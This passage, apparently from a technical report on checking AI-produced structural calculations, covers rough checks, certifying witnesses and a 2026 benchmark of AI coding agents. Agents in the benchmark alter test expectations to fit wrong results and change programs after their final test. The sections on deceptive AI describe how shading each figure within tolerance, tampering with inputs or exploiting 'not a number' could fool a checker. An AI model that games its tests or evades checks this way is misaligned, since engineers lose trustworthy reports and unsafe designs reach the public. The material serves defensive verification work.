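Correcting the shear might still not have saved the platform. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, report that the wall failed under about 65 m of water and needed to withstand 105 m for a safety factor of 1.5. The design code's shear strength formula predicted failure at 120 m, so an engineer who calculated the shear correctly and trusted that formula would apparently have approved the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed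 its own detailed analysis. A more elaborate finite element analysis, with a better model of cracked concrete, predicted failure at 62 m, close to the actual depth. The rough check could have shown that the original analysis was wrong, but engineers needed a better theory to find the wall's real strength.

The designers did check some locations by hand, but not the right ones. Their software covered several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones for these checks. It missed the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength. A checker needs to choose some locations without consulting the analysis, for instance by looking for places where the water pressure is highest and the wall has the least support.

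Wackers, who interviewed the designers and read the companies' internal reports, disputes that the error was easy to see. One professor had told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have found it. But reviewers had questioned the distorted shapes of some elements during the design, and two consultants had examined them. The elements in the tricells were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, well within the 45 degrees that a handbook allowed, and the designers of an earlier platform had used similar ones in the domes on top of its cells, so the team left them unchanged. Wackers makes a good case that this was a reasonable decision at the time. It was also the mistake that Brosnan warns about, since a dome on an earlier platform was poor evidence about a tricell wall on this one. Nobody seems to have worked out half the load on the wall, which required only arithmetic and no judgement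 about whether an element was too distorted.

The engineers went back to the methods of the slide-rule era and designed the whole replacement by hand. By the time new computer results were ready, they had finished the design and the builders had finished most of the structure. Collins and colleagues recommend hand calculations for every structure, however sophisticated the software.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

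At Sleipner, nobody ran the test that the design would have failed. The engineers navigating NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 saw their results disagree for months but did not find out why.

Mars Climate Orbiter periodically fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing nudged it off course. A program on the ground reported the size of each push in pound-seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), formatting faults made the program's files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of starting to use the files in April, the navigators could see that they understated the effect of the firings. The navigators tried to resolve the problem by e-mail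 and did not enter it in the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

Through the spring and summer, different ways of estimating the trajectory continued to give different results. Estimates based only on Doppler data, which measure the spacecraft's speed along the line to Earth, consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did.

The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. Over the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive an altitude as low as 80 km, so all these estimates passed a simple test against the limit. A test on the trend would have revealed a problem, because the estimate had dropped by half in about a week with no known cause. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared for one.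 The real altitude was about 57 km, and the spacecraft was lost.

The spacecraft's own software provided an independent recomputation. It calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the error. Four days after the loss, the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and two days later they had identified the factor of 4.45.

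Calculating the ratio of two results can reveal a confusion of units, which is the likely cause if they differ by a factor of 4.45, 9.81 or 1,000. A firm that uses AI can require in its procedure that a named person resolve any unexplained disagreement before a result is accepted, even if both results are within the limits.

### Self-checks compared with voting

Programmers can write rough checks into software so that a program tests its own results as it runs. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, compared such checks with voting between separately written versions of a program. Twenty-four programmers added self-checks to existing programs from the missile-interceptor experiment. On 100,000 new inputs, self-checks and voting detected the same number of faults, but different ones.

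The self-checks could test intermediate values, while voting compared only final answers. They also found faults that a million earlier comparisons between versions had missed. But some programmers wrote much better checks than others, and many checks raised false alarms. Neither method made the other unnecessary, which supports using rough checks alongside a second calculation. For the beam, this means testing the loads, reactions and joint forces as well as comparing the two final moments.

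### How much room the tests leave an AI

Rough checks are a very efficient way to catch an AI's mistakes, and a short program can run them on every beam in a building. If an AI misreads the 10 m span as 9 m, it gets a total of 317 kN, which fails the check. The main precaution is to keep the AI from supplying both values being compared, because AI agents tend to rely on generic consistency checks, which show only that a calculation agrees with itself.

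A deceptive AI can run the same tests first and submit only what passes, so the tests limit how far a false result can be from the true one. If the true peak moment is 441 kNm, the AI can claim anything down to 220 kNm and stay within the range, hiding up to half the moment. It can barely misstate the total load, provided the checker calculates that load from the drawings. A narrower range therefore protects better against deception, and the next step is to narrow the range, here by examining the joint. Some quantities also have guaranteed bounds that a checker can tighten by calculation.

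Small lies add up when a calculation multiplies several quantities together. Suppose this time that the beam's ends really are built in, so that 294 kNm is correct, and the AI shades the capacity instead. Most of an I-beam's bending strength comes from its two flanges. Ignoring the web between them, the plastic moment capacity is roughly

M = f × b × t × d,

where f is the stress at which the steel yields, b and t are the width and thickness of a flange, and d is the distance between the flanges. A checker estimates each of the four and accepts the AI's figure if it is within 10%. The AI overstates all four so that each true value is 90% of the claim. Every comparison passes, but the true capacity is

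0.9⁴ × 350 = 0.66 × 350 = 230 kNm.

The beam's use rises from 84% to 294 / 230 = 128%.

Honest errors of the same size would partly cancel. If each of the four values were equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the beam would be overloaded only when at least three fell on the unsafe side, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. A deceptive AI puts all four on the unsafe side every time. By chance, that happens once in 16 beams, so it should not happen on ten beams in a row. A checker who records the direction of each difference as well as its size can look for this pattern, although an honest AI with a systematic error, such as always rounding up, would produce it too.

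### Setting the tolerance on the final margin

The 10% tolerance went wrong because nobody had related it to how much the beam could spare. At 84% use, the capacity can fall by 16% before the beam fails the code check. If n multiplied quantities may each be too favourable by a fraction e, and U is the share of capacity in use, the beam is still adequate as long as

(1 − e)ⁿ ≥ U, or e ≤ 1 − U^(1/n).

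For U = 0.84, the limit on each quantity is 4.3% with four quantities and 1.7% with ten. With four quantities, the limit on each is 12% for a beam at 60% use but only 1.3% for one at 95%, so no single tolerance per step suits all these cases.

Testing only the end result is simpler. The checker puts their own four estimates through the formula, divides the moment by the resulting capacity, and accepts the beam only if the answer is far enough below 100% to allow for error in the estimates. If the checker's capacity could be 5% too high, the limit should be 95%. In the shaded example, a checker with accurate figures gets 128% and rejects the beam, even though each of the AI's figures was within about 10% of the checker's. The calculation should also include the loads, since an AI that can't shade the capacity may shade the load instead.

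The checker shouldn't count the design code's safety factors as part of this margin. Hanson points out that they cover simplified models, approximate formulas and rounding, but not human error. The 35% added to the beam's permanent load is reserved for those inaccuracies, so only the 16% left over can absorb a mistake or a lie.

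## Results that can be checked without trusting their source

A rough check can show only that a result is plausible, but for some problems a short calculation proves that the result is correct. This usually takes extra data, called a witness, which whoever produced the answer supplies along with it. For example, the greatest common divisor of 441 and 294 is 147. Division confirms that 147 goes into both numbers, but leaves open whether a larger number does too. The witness is the equation

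147 = 441 − 294.

A reader can check that the greatest common divisor of 441 and 294 is 147 without knowing who found the answer or how. Both numbers are multiples of 147, and any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 147, so no common divisor can be larger.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that supplies a witness with every answer. A short checking program receives the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct for that input. Structural engineers had such witnesses decades before the term existed, and some of the simplest apply to the 10 m beam.

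### Proving what the beam can carry

When one section of a steel beam reaches its plastic moment capacity (350 kNm for the 10 m beam), it starts to rotate like a hinge while still resisting that moment. Any further load shifts to other parts of the beam. The beam collapses only when it has enough of these plastic hinges to become a mechanism, a linkage that can move freely.

*Plastic Analysis* (Caprani, 2008) gives two theorems that bound the collapse load of beams and frames. By the lower-bound theorem, a structure can carry a load if any distribution of moments balances that load and nowhere exceeds the capacity. By the upper-bound theorem, any mechanism gives a load that the structure cannot exceed. *Extended limit design theorems for continuous media* (Drucker, Prager and Greenberg, 1952) extended earlier results on safe loads to any perfectly plastic material (one that keeps yielding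 at constant stress) and to any history of loading.

The AI's moment diagram for the beam is a witness for the lower-bound theorem. At a distance x from one end, the diagram gives a moment of

M(x) = −294 + 176x − 17.6x²,

where a minus sign means that the beam bends upwards over the support. The checker first confirms that the diagram balances the load, which requires the number in front of x² to be half of 35.25 with a minus sign. The largest moment is then 294 kNm at the ends, with 147 kNm at mid-span, and both are below 350 kNm. If the ends can carry their share, this proves that the beam can carry 35.25 kN/m. The checker doesn't have to know where the diagram came from.

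For the upper bound, imagine hinges at both ends and at mid-span. If each half of the beam rotates by a small angle θ, the middle drops by 5θ metres and the load drops by 2.5θ on average. The load does work of w × 10 × 2.5θ = 25wθ. The end hinges turn through θ and the middle one through 2θ, so together they absorb 350 × 4θ = 1,400θ. The two are equal at

w = 16Mp/L² = 16 × 350 / 10² = 56 kN/m,

where Mp is the plastic moment capacity. At any higher load, the beam cannot absorb the work, and it collapses.

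| Claim about the beam with built-in ends | Witness | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| It carries 35.25 kN/m | 294 kNm at the ends, 147 at mid-span | Balanced, and nowhere above 350 |
| It carries 42 kN/m | 350 at the ends, 175 at mid-span | Balanced, and nowhere above 350 |
| It carries 56 kN/m | 350 at the ends, 350 at mid-span | Balanced, and nowhere above 350 |
| It cannot carry 60 kN/m | Hinges at the ends and mid-span | The load does 1,500θ of work and the hinges absorb 1,400θ |

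The second row is the AI's own diagram scaled up until the ends reach capacity. The third and fourth rows together establish the answer as 56 kN/m, because the lower and upper bounds meet there. If an AI claimed 60 kN/m, the last row would refute it, however much computer output the AI attached.

A collapse mechanism can also prove that a question has no answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) includes a task in which the model has to calculate the moments left in a two-span beam with a settled support after loading and unloading. In the flawed version, the load is above the collapse load, so the beam would collapse before it could be unloaded. A checker can establish this from one mechanism without reading the model's explanation.

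### What the theorems assume

The lower-bound theorem allows any balanced diagram, which helps because nobody knows exactly how much a real joint will rotate. The beam can take 350 kNm at mid-span, and the mid-span and end moments must add up to 441 kNm, so the ends need to resist only 441 − 350 = 91 kNm. An AI could supply this diagram without claiming that the ends are rigid. The checker would need to confirm only that the joints and columns can keep resisting 91 kNm while the joints rotate.

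The fin plate that the drawings showed cannot do this, because its four bolts can resist at most 22 kNm. Putting 22 kNm into the mechanism for each end hinge gives

25w = 22 + 2 × 350 + 22 = 744, so w = 29.8 kN/m.

This is below the 35.25 kN/m that the beam has to carry, so the beam as drawn fails. The AI's diagram was a valid proof for a beam with built-in ends, which this beam doesn't have.

Heyman (2018), in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, illustrates the same problem with a four-legged table. A computer will correctly solve the equations for four legs resting on a rigid floor, giving W/4 per leg for a weight W at the centre. But a stiff table on stiff paving will rock, and when one leg is off the ground, it carries nothing and the two beside it carry W/2 each.

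Whether legs designed for W/4 are good enough depends on how they fail. Short legs of soft steel would squash a little at constant force until the other two legs touched the ground and carried their share of the load. Glass legs would shatter, and slender legs would buckle and lose their strength. The theorems therefore apply only if the material is ductile and nothing buckles. For the beam, this means a sturdy enough steel section, a joint that can rotate without breaking, and a slab or bracing that stops the compressed side from moving sideways.

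The loads also have to be right, because neither theorem checks them. The theorems don't limit how far the beam sags either, so the sag needs a separate calculation.

### Bounds from linear programming

The search for the best moment diagram is an example of linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy limits that are also weighted sums. Dorn and Greenberg (1957), in *Linear programming and plastic limit analysis of structures*, brought the two subjects together. The general problem is to choose x to

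maximise cᵀx, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

Here x is a list of unknowns, c holds their weights, and A and b set the limits. Every such problem has a partner, called its dual, which is to choose y to

minimise yᵀb, subject to yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and y ≥ 0.

Any x and y that respect their limits satisfy

cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

The first step uses the limit on y, and the second uses the limit on x. Every allowed y therefore gives an upper bound on the best possible answer. If the two ends are equal, both x and y are optimal.

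For the beam, x holds the end and mid-span moments, and the load they balance is 8/L² = 0.08 times their sum. Each moment can be at most 350, which gives a load of 56 kN/m. The dual solution y = (0.08, 0.08) gives an upper bound of 0.08 × 350 + 0.08 × 350, which is also 56 kN/m. In the dual, y describes the mechanism, so the upper-bound theorem for frames is an instance of duality. The approach also works for varying loads. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* calculates, from below and above, the largest varying load under which its beam eventually stops yielding, using linear programming for the lower, static bound.

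Given x and y, the checker multiplies each by A, compares the results with the limits and compares two totals. This takes far less work than the search. McConnell and colleagues note that ordinary solvers round their numbers, so the two totals rarely match exactly. They fix this by having the solver also report which limits hold exactly at the optimum, and then recomputing x and y in exact fractions. An engineer can often skip this. If a feasible diagram gives 55.9 kN/m and a mechanism gives 56.1, the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the load.

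Similar bounds work even when the answer is extremely hard to find. McConnell and colleagues cite a round trip through 85,900 cities, found by a program whose method didn't guarantee the shortest trip. Other researchers then divided the possible trips into groups and used linear programming to calculate a lower bound on the length of the trips in each group, which proved that no trip is shorter. An AI could support a claim to have found the lightest possible frame in the same way. Without a dual solution, the checker would know only that the frame is strong enough.

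### Putting the answer back into the equations

Finite element programs solve K u = f for the movements u, given the stiffness K and the loads f. To check a proposed answer û, one can put it back into the equations and compute the residual,

r = f − K û,

which is the force left unbalanced at each node. No witness is needed beyond the answer itself. With n unknowns and a full matrix, solving the equations takes about n³/3 multiplications, while the residual takes n². For 10,000 unknowns, the residual is over 3,000 times cheaper. In most structural models K consists mainly of zeros, which makes both jobs faster.

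A small residual does not always mean a small error. Since K(u − û) = r, the error is K⁻¹r, and this leads to

‖u − û‖ / ‖u‖ ≤ κ × ‖r‖ / ‖f‖, with κ = ‖K‖ × ‖K⁻¹‖.

The double bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. The condition number κ is large when a structure is very stiff against some movements and very soft against others.

Suppose a spring of stiffness 1 N/mm ties a trolley to a wall, and a spring of 1,000 N/mm ties a second trolley to the first. Forces of 1 N pull the trolleys apart. The first trolley should stay where it is and the second should move 0.001 mm. An answer of 0.001 and 0.002 mm leaves a residual of only 0.07% of the load. A checker who looked only at the residual would accept this answer, although its error is 141% of the true movement. The condition number is about 4,000, so the formula gives an upper limit of 283% for the error, which is correct but about twice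 the actual error.

The forces in this wrong answer are nearly right. The stiff spring still stretches by 0.001 mm and carries 1 N, and the soft one carries 0.001 N instead of nothing. In a ductile frame, a small residual likewise means that the member forces balance a load very close to the intended one. If those forces are within the members' strength, the lower-bound theorem proves that the frame can carry the load they balance. The checker needs κ mainly for the movements, such as the sag of a floor. The checker should not simply take κ from the AI, but computing a guaranteed value can take as much work as solving the equations again.

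The case where K u = f has no solution also has a witness, which McConnell and colleagues describe as a vector c with cᵀK = 0 and cᵀf ≠ 0. If some u solved the equations, cᵀf would equal cᵀK u, which is zero, contradicting cᵀf ≠ 0. In a structure, c is a movement that meets no resistance but that the load pushes along. For a beam held only by a pin at one end, c is a rotation about the pin.

None of this tests whether K and f describe the real structure. In the two-element model of the 10 m beam, the computed sag gives a residual of zero whether or not the real joints can hold the ends.

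### Checking a matrix product at random

The plastic theorems assume that nothing buckles, and the simplest theory of buckling has a witness of its own. Compression makes a structure less stiff against sideways movement, so that its stiffness falls from K to K − λG, where G describes the effect of the design load and λ is a multiple of that load. The structure is stable if every movement x meets some resistance, meaning that xᵀ(K − λG)x is positive. An AI can prove this by supplying a triangular matrix T, with no zeros on its diagonal, such that

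T Tᵀ = K − λG.

The resistance is then ‖Tᵀx‖², which is positive for every nonzero movement x. If the unloaded structure is also stable, the same witness proves stability under every smaller load.

The checker still has to confirm the product T Tᵀ. Multiplying two full n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks whether AB = C in about 3n² steps. The checker picks a vector x of random zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. If the results differ, C is wrong.

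A wrong C passes the test with probability at most one half. Let X = AB − C. Because C is wrong, X has a nonzero entry, say in position j of some row. The test misses the error only if Xx = 0. Whatever the other entries of x are, changing xⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. For example, suppose the correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. Of the four possible vectors x, (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not.

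Each repeat of the test with a new random vector halves the risk, so after 20 runs the risk is below one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 runs take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion to compute the full product.

The limit of one half holds for every wrong matrix, whereas the detection rates measured in hospitals depended on which errors people happened to make. But the AI must hand over its matrix before the checker draws the random vectors, because an AI that knew them could construct a wrong matrix that passes. Rounding also weakens the test. Two results computed in ordinary decimals seldom match exactly, so the checker has to allow a tolerance, and a small error can fall within it.

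Even an exact proof of stability would be about an ideal structure. Real columns are slightly crooked and may yield as they bend, so they can fail at lower loads than this theory gives.

### How far off a finite element result can be

A program can solve its equations perfectly and still give the wrong stresses, because finite elements can take only simple shapes and the real structure can take others. In 1947, William Prager and John Synge published a way to measure this error. Their method requires a second set of internal forces that exactly balances the load.

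A taut cable is a simple example. Let its span, its tension and the load per unit length all be 1. The vertical force inside the true cable then changes steadily from −0.5 at one end to +0.5 at the other. A model with two straight elements gives −0.25 in the left half and +0.25 in the right. As a witness, the AI supplies any force that increases at the same rate as the load, such as p(x) = x − 0.4. The difference between two forces is measured here by squaring it, adding it up along the cable and taking the square root. The Prager–Synge identity is

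(error of the model)² + (error of the witness)² = (difference between the two)².

The checker can compute the right-hand side without knowing the true solution. Here the difference is 0.176, so the model's error cannot exceed that. (The actual error is 0.144, and the witness is off by 0.1.) The true force measures 0.289 on the same scale, so the checker can guarantee only that the error is at most 61% of the true force, and would require more elements. The bound would be valid even with a worse witness, though a better one would tighten it.

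Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026), in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes*, tested bounds of this type on meshes with badly shaped elements. In 49 computations, the guaranteed bound was never smaller than the true error. A common alternative, which smooths the computed result and takes the size of the change as an estimate of the error, underestimated the error in every run on a square region.

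The difference arises because the guaranteed bound contains no unknown constant and does not assume that the elements have good shapes. Distortion can therefore make the bound overstate the error but never understate it. A guaranteed bound would have given the Sleipner designers a limit on the error to consider when they decided to keep their distorted elements, although a reinforced concrete wall is much harder to analyze than the problems in these tests.

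Finding balanced forces for the whole mesh at once typically takes more computation than the original analysis. Chouly and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation because it solves a small separate problem around each node, with at most 43 unknowns in their experiments. If an AI does this work, the checker only has to confirm that the forces pass correctly from element to element and balance the load in each one, and then add up the differences.

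The theory covers one basic equation, which describes stretched membranes and steady heat flow, among other things. All the experiments were in two dimensions. The basic bound applies to the total error over the whole structure, so a serious error at one joint could be a small part of it. Chouly and colleagues extend the bound to single quantities of interest. They solved their equations directly and did not analyze the error that an approximate solver would add.

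### Machine-checked proof

A witness can also be a complete mathematical proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq accept a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Whoever makes the claim supplies a formal statement and its proof. Writing the proof may take months, but checking it needs only computer time.

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2025), in *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements*, have done this for the most common family of finite elements. A finite element consists of a shape, a set of polynomials that describe how a quantity can vary inside it, and a set of values, usually at nodes. Each choice of values must fit exactly one of the polynomials. On a straight element with a node at each end, for example, the two node values determine one straight line. Boldo and colleagues proved this property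 for triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in any dimension, with polynomials of any degree.

This is a long way from a proof that a structural analysis program is correct. Boldo and colleagues call their result a necessary first step towards proving the whole finite element method correct, and they also want to cover rounding errors in the programs. The same line of research has already produced a correctness proof for a program that solves a one-dimensional wave equation. For now, it is much easier to prove that a single result is correct than to prove that the program that produced it is.

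A formal proof can also rest on things that the kernel has not checked. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a number theory paper, states that its Lean proof assumes two published results as axioms and runs its large computations outside the kernel. A reader has to trust those results, as well as Lean's compiler and interpreter. Someone who receives a formal proof from an AI should therefore read the statement and the list of axioms, though not necessarily the proof.

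For the 10 m beam, a proof assistant could confirm that M(x) stays between −350 and 350 kNm along the span. A theorem concluding that the beam is safe would also have to assume that the ends can resist 294 kNm. For a fin plate, that assumption would be as false as it was in the original calculation, but it would appear in the statement of the theorem, where an engineer is more likely to notice it than in forty pages of output. McConnell and colleagues report a similar benefit from writing checking programs for LEDA, a software library, which exposed hidden assumptions in some of its specifications. One such assumption, in a routine for analysing networks, was that every point had at least one connection.

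### Trying to deceive the checker

A valid witness is equally good evidence whether it comes from a careful engineer, a mistaken AI or a deceptive one. If a deceptive AI supplies a moment diagram that balances the correct load and stays within the strength of the real beam and joints, the beam can carry the load. A persuasive explanation does not help an AI that cannot supply a witness. Requiring a valid witness is therefore a much stronger defence than a high detection rate.

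A deceptive AI can still tamper with the parts around the proof, such as the statement of the problem. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list. Checking that the output is in order isn't enough, because the program may have replaced the items with others. The checking program should keep its own copy of the input where the sorting program cannot change it. For the beam, that input has to come from the drawings and the client's requirements, because the AI's model file contains the false supports.

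The checking program may have faults too. Suppose it rejects a beam if the moment is greater than 350. In most programming languages, a comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so an AI's moment diagram containing this value would pass. A program that tests the diagram at only a few points could miss a peak between them. The best protection is to keep the checking program short. In LEDA, the program that finds the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) also uses a proof assistant to show that the checkers accept a witness if and only if it is valid.

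The conditions of the theorem are the easiest target, because the witness can be perfect and still not apply. The diagram with 294 kNm at the ends is an example. A firm can require separate confirmation of each condition, but confirming that a joint is ductile or that a slab restrains the beam takes engineering knowledge and information about the real structure. The mathematics also cannot supply the strength of the steel, and if the capacity of 350 kNm is wrong, so is every row of the table of claims.

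Even when the AI is honest, requiring a witness can also force the firm to strengthen a safe beam or spend more time analysing it, because the AI may fail to find a diagram that proves the design is safe. This should rarely happen with beams, since linear programming can find the best diagram almost instantly.

### Problems without a cheap witness

Many of the hardest calculations in engineering have no comparable check. In a strong earthquake, parts of a building yield, and engineers calculate the building's motion in thousands of small time steps. A checker can confirm with little computation that each step nearly satisfies the equations of motion, but this may be weak evidence that the final result is accurate. If the distance between two nearby motions doubled every second, an error in the first second could grow by a factor of about a billion over a 30-second earthquake, unless the motions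 first got as far apart as they can. Damping keeps errors much smaller than this in most buildings, but proving that it does so in a particular building can be harder than the original calculation.

Turbulent wind around a tower is unpredictable in the same way. It also contains swirls too small for most programs to follow, so engineers usually solve averaged equations with an approximate model of the turbulence. A small residual then proves that the program has solved the averaged equations, but it is no evidence that the turbulence model is right for that tower. Checking the model requires a wind tunnel test or measurements on a real tower.

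Fatigue cracks grow under repeated loads far below the strength of the steel, and often start at flaws too small to see. Engineers predict the life of a welded joint from tests on similar joints, and the results of those tests scatter widely. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but a checker can't confirm the predicted life by substituting it into an equation. The theorems on varying loads don't help either, because they can rule out a gradual build-up of permanent bending but not the growth of a crack. The best checks for such a joint are a second calculation from the original data, tests on specimens, and regular inspections while the structure is in use.

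## AI systems that check AI calculations

When there is no quick way to verify a result, the only way to check it is to calculate it again. If a firm's AI designs hundreds of beams a day, its engineers can't recalculate them all, so the firm will be tempted to give that job to another AI. An AI checker is useful only if it flags wrong results and passes correct ones, and its performance on design work is a poor predictor of how well it does either.

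### Writing programs and writing tests

The most direct evidence comes from finite element programs. In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 language models 17 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks are much harder than the floor beam and include metal that yields, thin plates that bend, joints that tear open and solid bodies that vibrate. Each task asks for one Python function and specifies its inputs, equations and required behaviour in detail. The model wrote the function in a single response, without running any code, and an attempt counted as correct only if its output matched a reference program's on every test input.

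The same models also wrote tests for these functions. A test counted as working only if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty programs that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared for it. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Working tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
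| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Of the 15 models, Fable wrote the highest number of correct programs, but only half of its tests worked. Luna ranked third at writing tests, although little more than half of its programs were correct. Fable solved one version of a plate-bending task in all five attempts, but none of its tests for it worked. On a task about rubber-like material, all of Fable's tests worked but only 40% of Astra's did.

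A firm's best designer may therefore be a poor choice as its checker. The combined score also doesn't show whether a failed test was too strict or too lenient. The difference matters to the firm because a test that is too lenient can let a bad beam through, whereas one that is too strict wastes an engineer's time.

### Three attempts at the same task

Six of the models also tried the tasks as agents that could run and revise their programs before submitting them. In SimpleAgent, the simpler of two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance of getting all three right.

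Both figures come from the same five attempts per task. If c of the five succeed, the chance that a random three of them include a success, and the chance that all three are successes, are

P(at least one) = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / 10 and P(all three) = C(c, 3) / 10,

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. Opus solved 13 of the 17 tasks every time. On the other four it succeeded once, twice, twice and three times. Those four tasks add 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.4 to the total for at least one success, but only 0.1 to the total for three successes:

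(13 + 3.4) / 17 = 96.5% and (13 + 0.1) / 17 = 77.1%.

The higher figure is useful to a firm only if someone can reliably tell which of the three programs is correct. Otherwise, the lower figure is a better guide to what the firm can depend on.

Letting a model run its own code did not always make it more dependable. Across 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12. Luna's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of succeeding all three times fell from 38.8% to 38.2%.

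### Why wrong programs passed their own tests

Across the two set-ups, the agents submitted 249 wrong programs. To find out how these got past the agents' own checks, Hamdi and colleagues had three language models read the record of each run and sort the weaknesses into six kinds. A fourth model settled the 145 cases on which the three disagreed. One submission could have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Wrong submissions | Equivalent for the 10 m beam |
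|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 182 (73.1%) | Testing a beam program only on built-in ends |
| Generic checks | 175 (70.3%) | Accepting 294 kNm because the reactions add up to the load |
| Mistake shared by program and test | 71 (28.5%) | Using wL²/12 for both the result and the expected value |
| Test altered to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Changing a correct expected value of 441 kNm to 294 |
| Change after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | Choosing a lighter section after the check |
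| Test too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | Allowing a difference of 450 kNm, so that a moment of zero passes |

GPT-5.6 Sol's program for vibrating solids is an example of poor coverage. The agent tested it only on a cube with its edges along the axes, and the program failed on a mesh of distorted elements. On the same task, an agent running GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, relied on generic checks. It confirmed that the stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the body responded properly when moved as a whole, and took this as proof that the method was right. But a symmetric stiffness matrix can still contain wrong numbers, and this program also failed on the distorted mesh. More than half of the wrong submissions combined poor coverage with generic checks.

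In the example of a shared mistake, Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, had to track the stress in a metal that gets stronger as it yields. The agent misread one material parameter and used that misreading in both its calculation and its tests' expected results. Its tests therefore passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed. More thorough testing based on the same misreading would not have revealed the error.

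On a related task, Kimi K3 had the correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value. The agent then replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone, but the final list of passed tests would have misled a reader who saw nothing else.

Two of Luna's runs illustrate the rarest weaknesses. In one, after the tests had passed, the agent changed how its program updated the permanent strain. The new version gave a negative total, although accumulated strain can only grow. SimpleAgent made this easy because it required the last execution to finish without an error but did not require that execution to use the submitted version. In the other run, the agent allowed an error larger than the movement it was trying to predict, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program failed all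 six benchmark checks in that run.

These percentages describe only wrong submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not sort the tests behind the correct submissions, and those tests may have had poor coverage nearly as often. The 73.1% therefore does not mean that better coverage would have prevented most of the failures. The figure for shared mistakes is easier to act on. An agent that misreads the specification cannot correct its mistake with a test based on the same misreading, so someone else has to read the specification.

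### A tester that cannot read the program

Hamdi and colleagues then tried splitting the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. Both receive the specification but keep separate conversations.

The coder writes a program and can run it up to three times before it has to hand a version to the tester. The tester gets a compiled copy, which it can run but not read, and never sees the coder's conversation. It works out from the specification what the program should produce, then writes and runs tests. It sends the coder comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves or the full output. The coder then revises the program and hands over a new version.

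The tests stay in place between versions, so a correction that breaks something else should show up in the next round. The tester can add, rewrite or remove tests. Only the tester can approve the final program, and every test still in the set must pass.

With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%, even though Astra was the better test writer. The two arrangements produced six and ten wrong programs out of 85, respectively, a difference too small to rank them. Writing tests in a single response is also a different task from running them and following up on the results.

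One run with Fable as coder shows what the tester can add. Fable's first program, for a rubber-like material, matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. The point inside the boundary should have moved with it but did not, which led Fable to find a wrong derivative. The third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests that Astra had built up by then. Many failed agents relied on generic checks like the sideways movement, but it was useful here because Astra used it to look for an error rather than to prove there was none.

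All 170 runs ended with the tester approving a program, and 16 of those programs were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 were among the 20 programs approved on two tasks that required the same difficult step, writing the formulas for a triangular plate element from scratch. On the other 15 tasks, the testers approved 150 programs, and one was wrong. When the researchers supplied the formulas for the plate element, both pairs solved the plate task every time.

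An engineer who saw only the approvals could not have told these groups apart. The tester could send programs back, but it never ended a run by refusing approval. For structural work, the ability to flag those two tasks as unconfirmed would have been more useful than a few more points of average accuracy.

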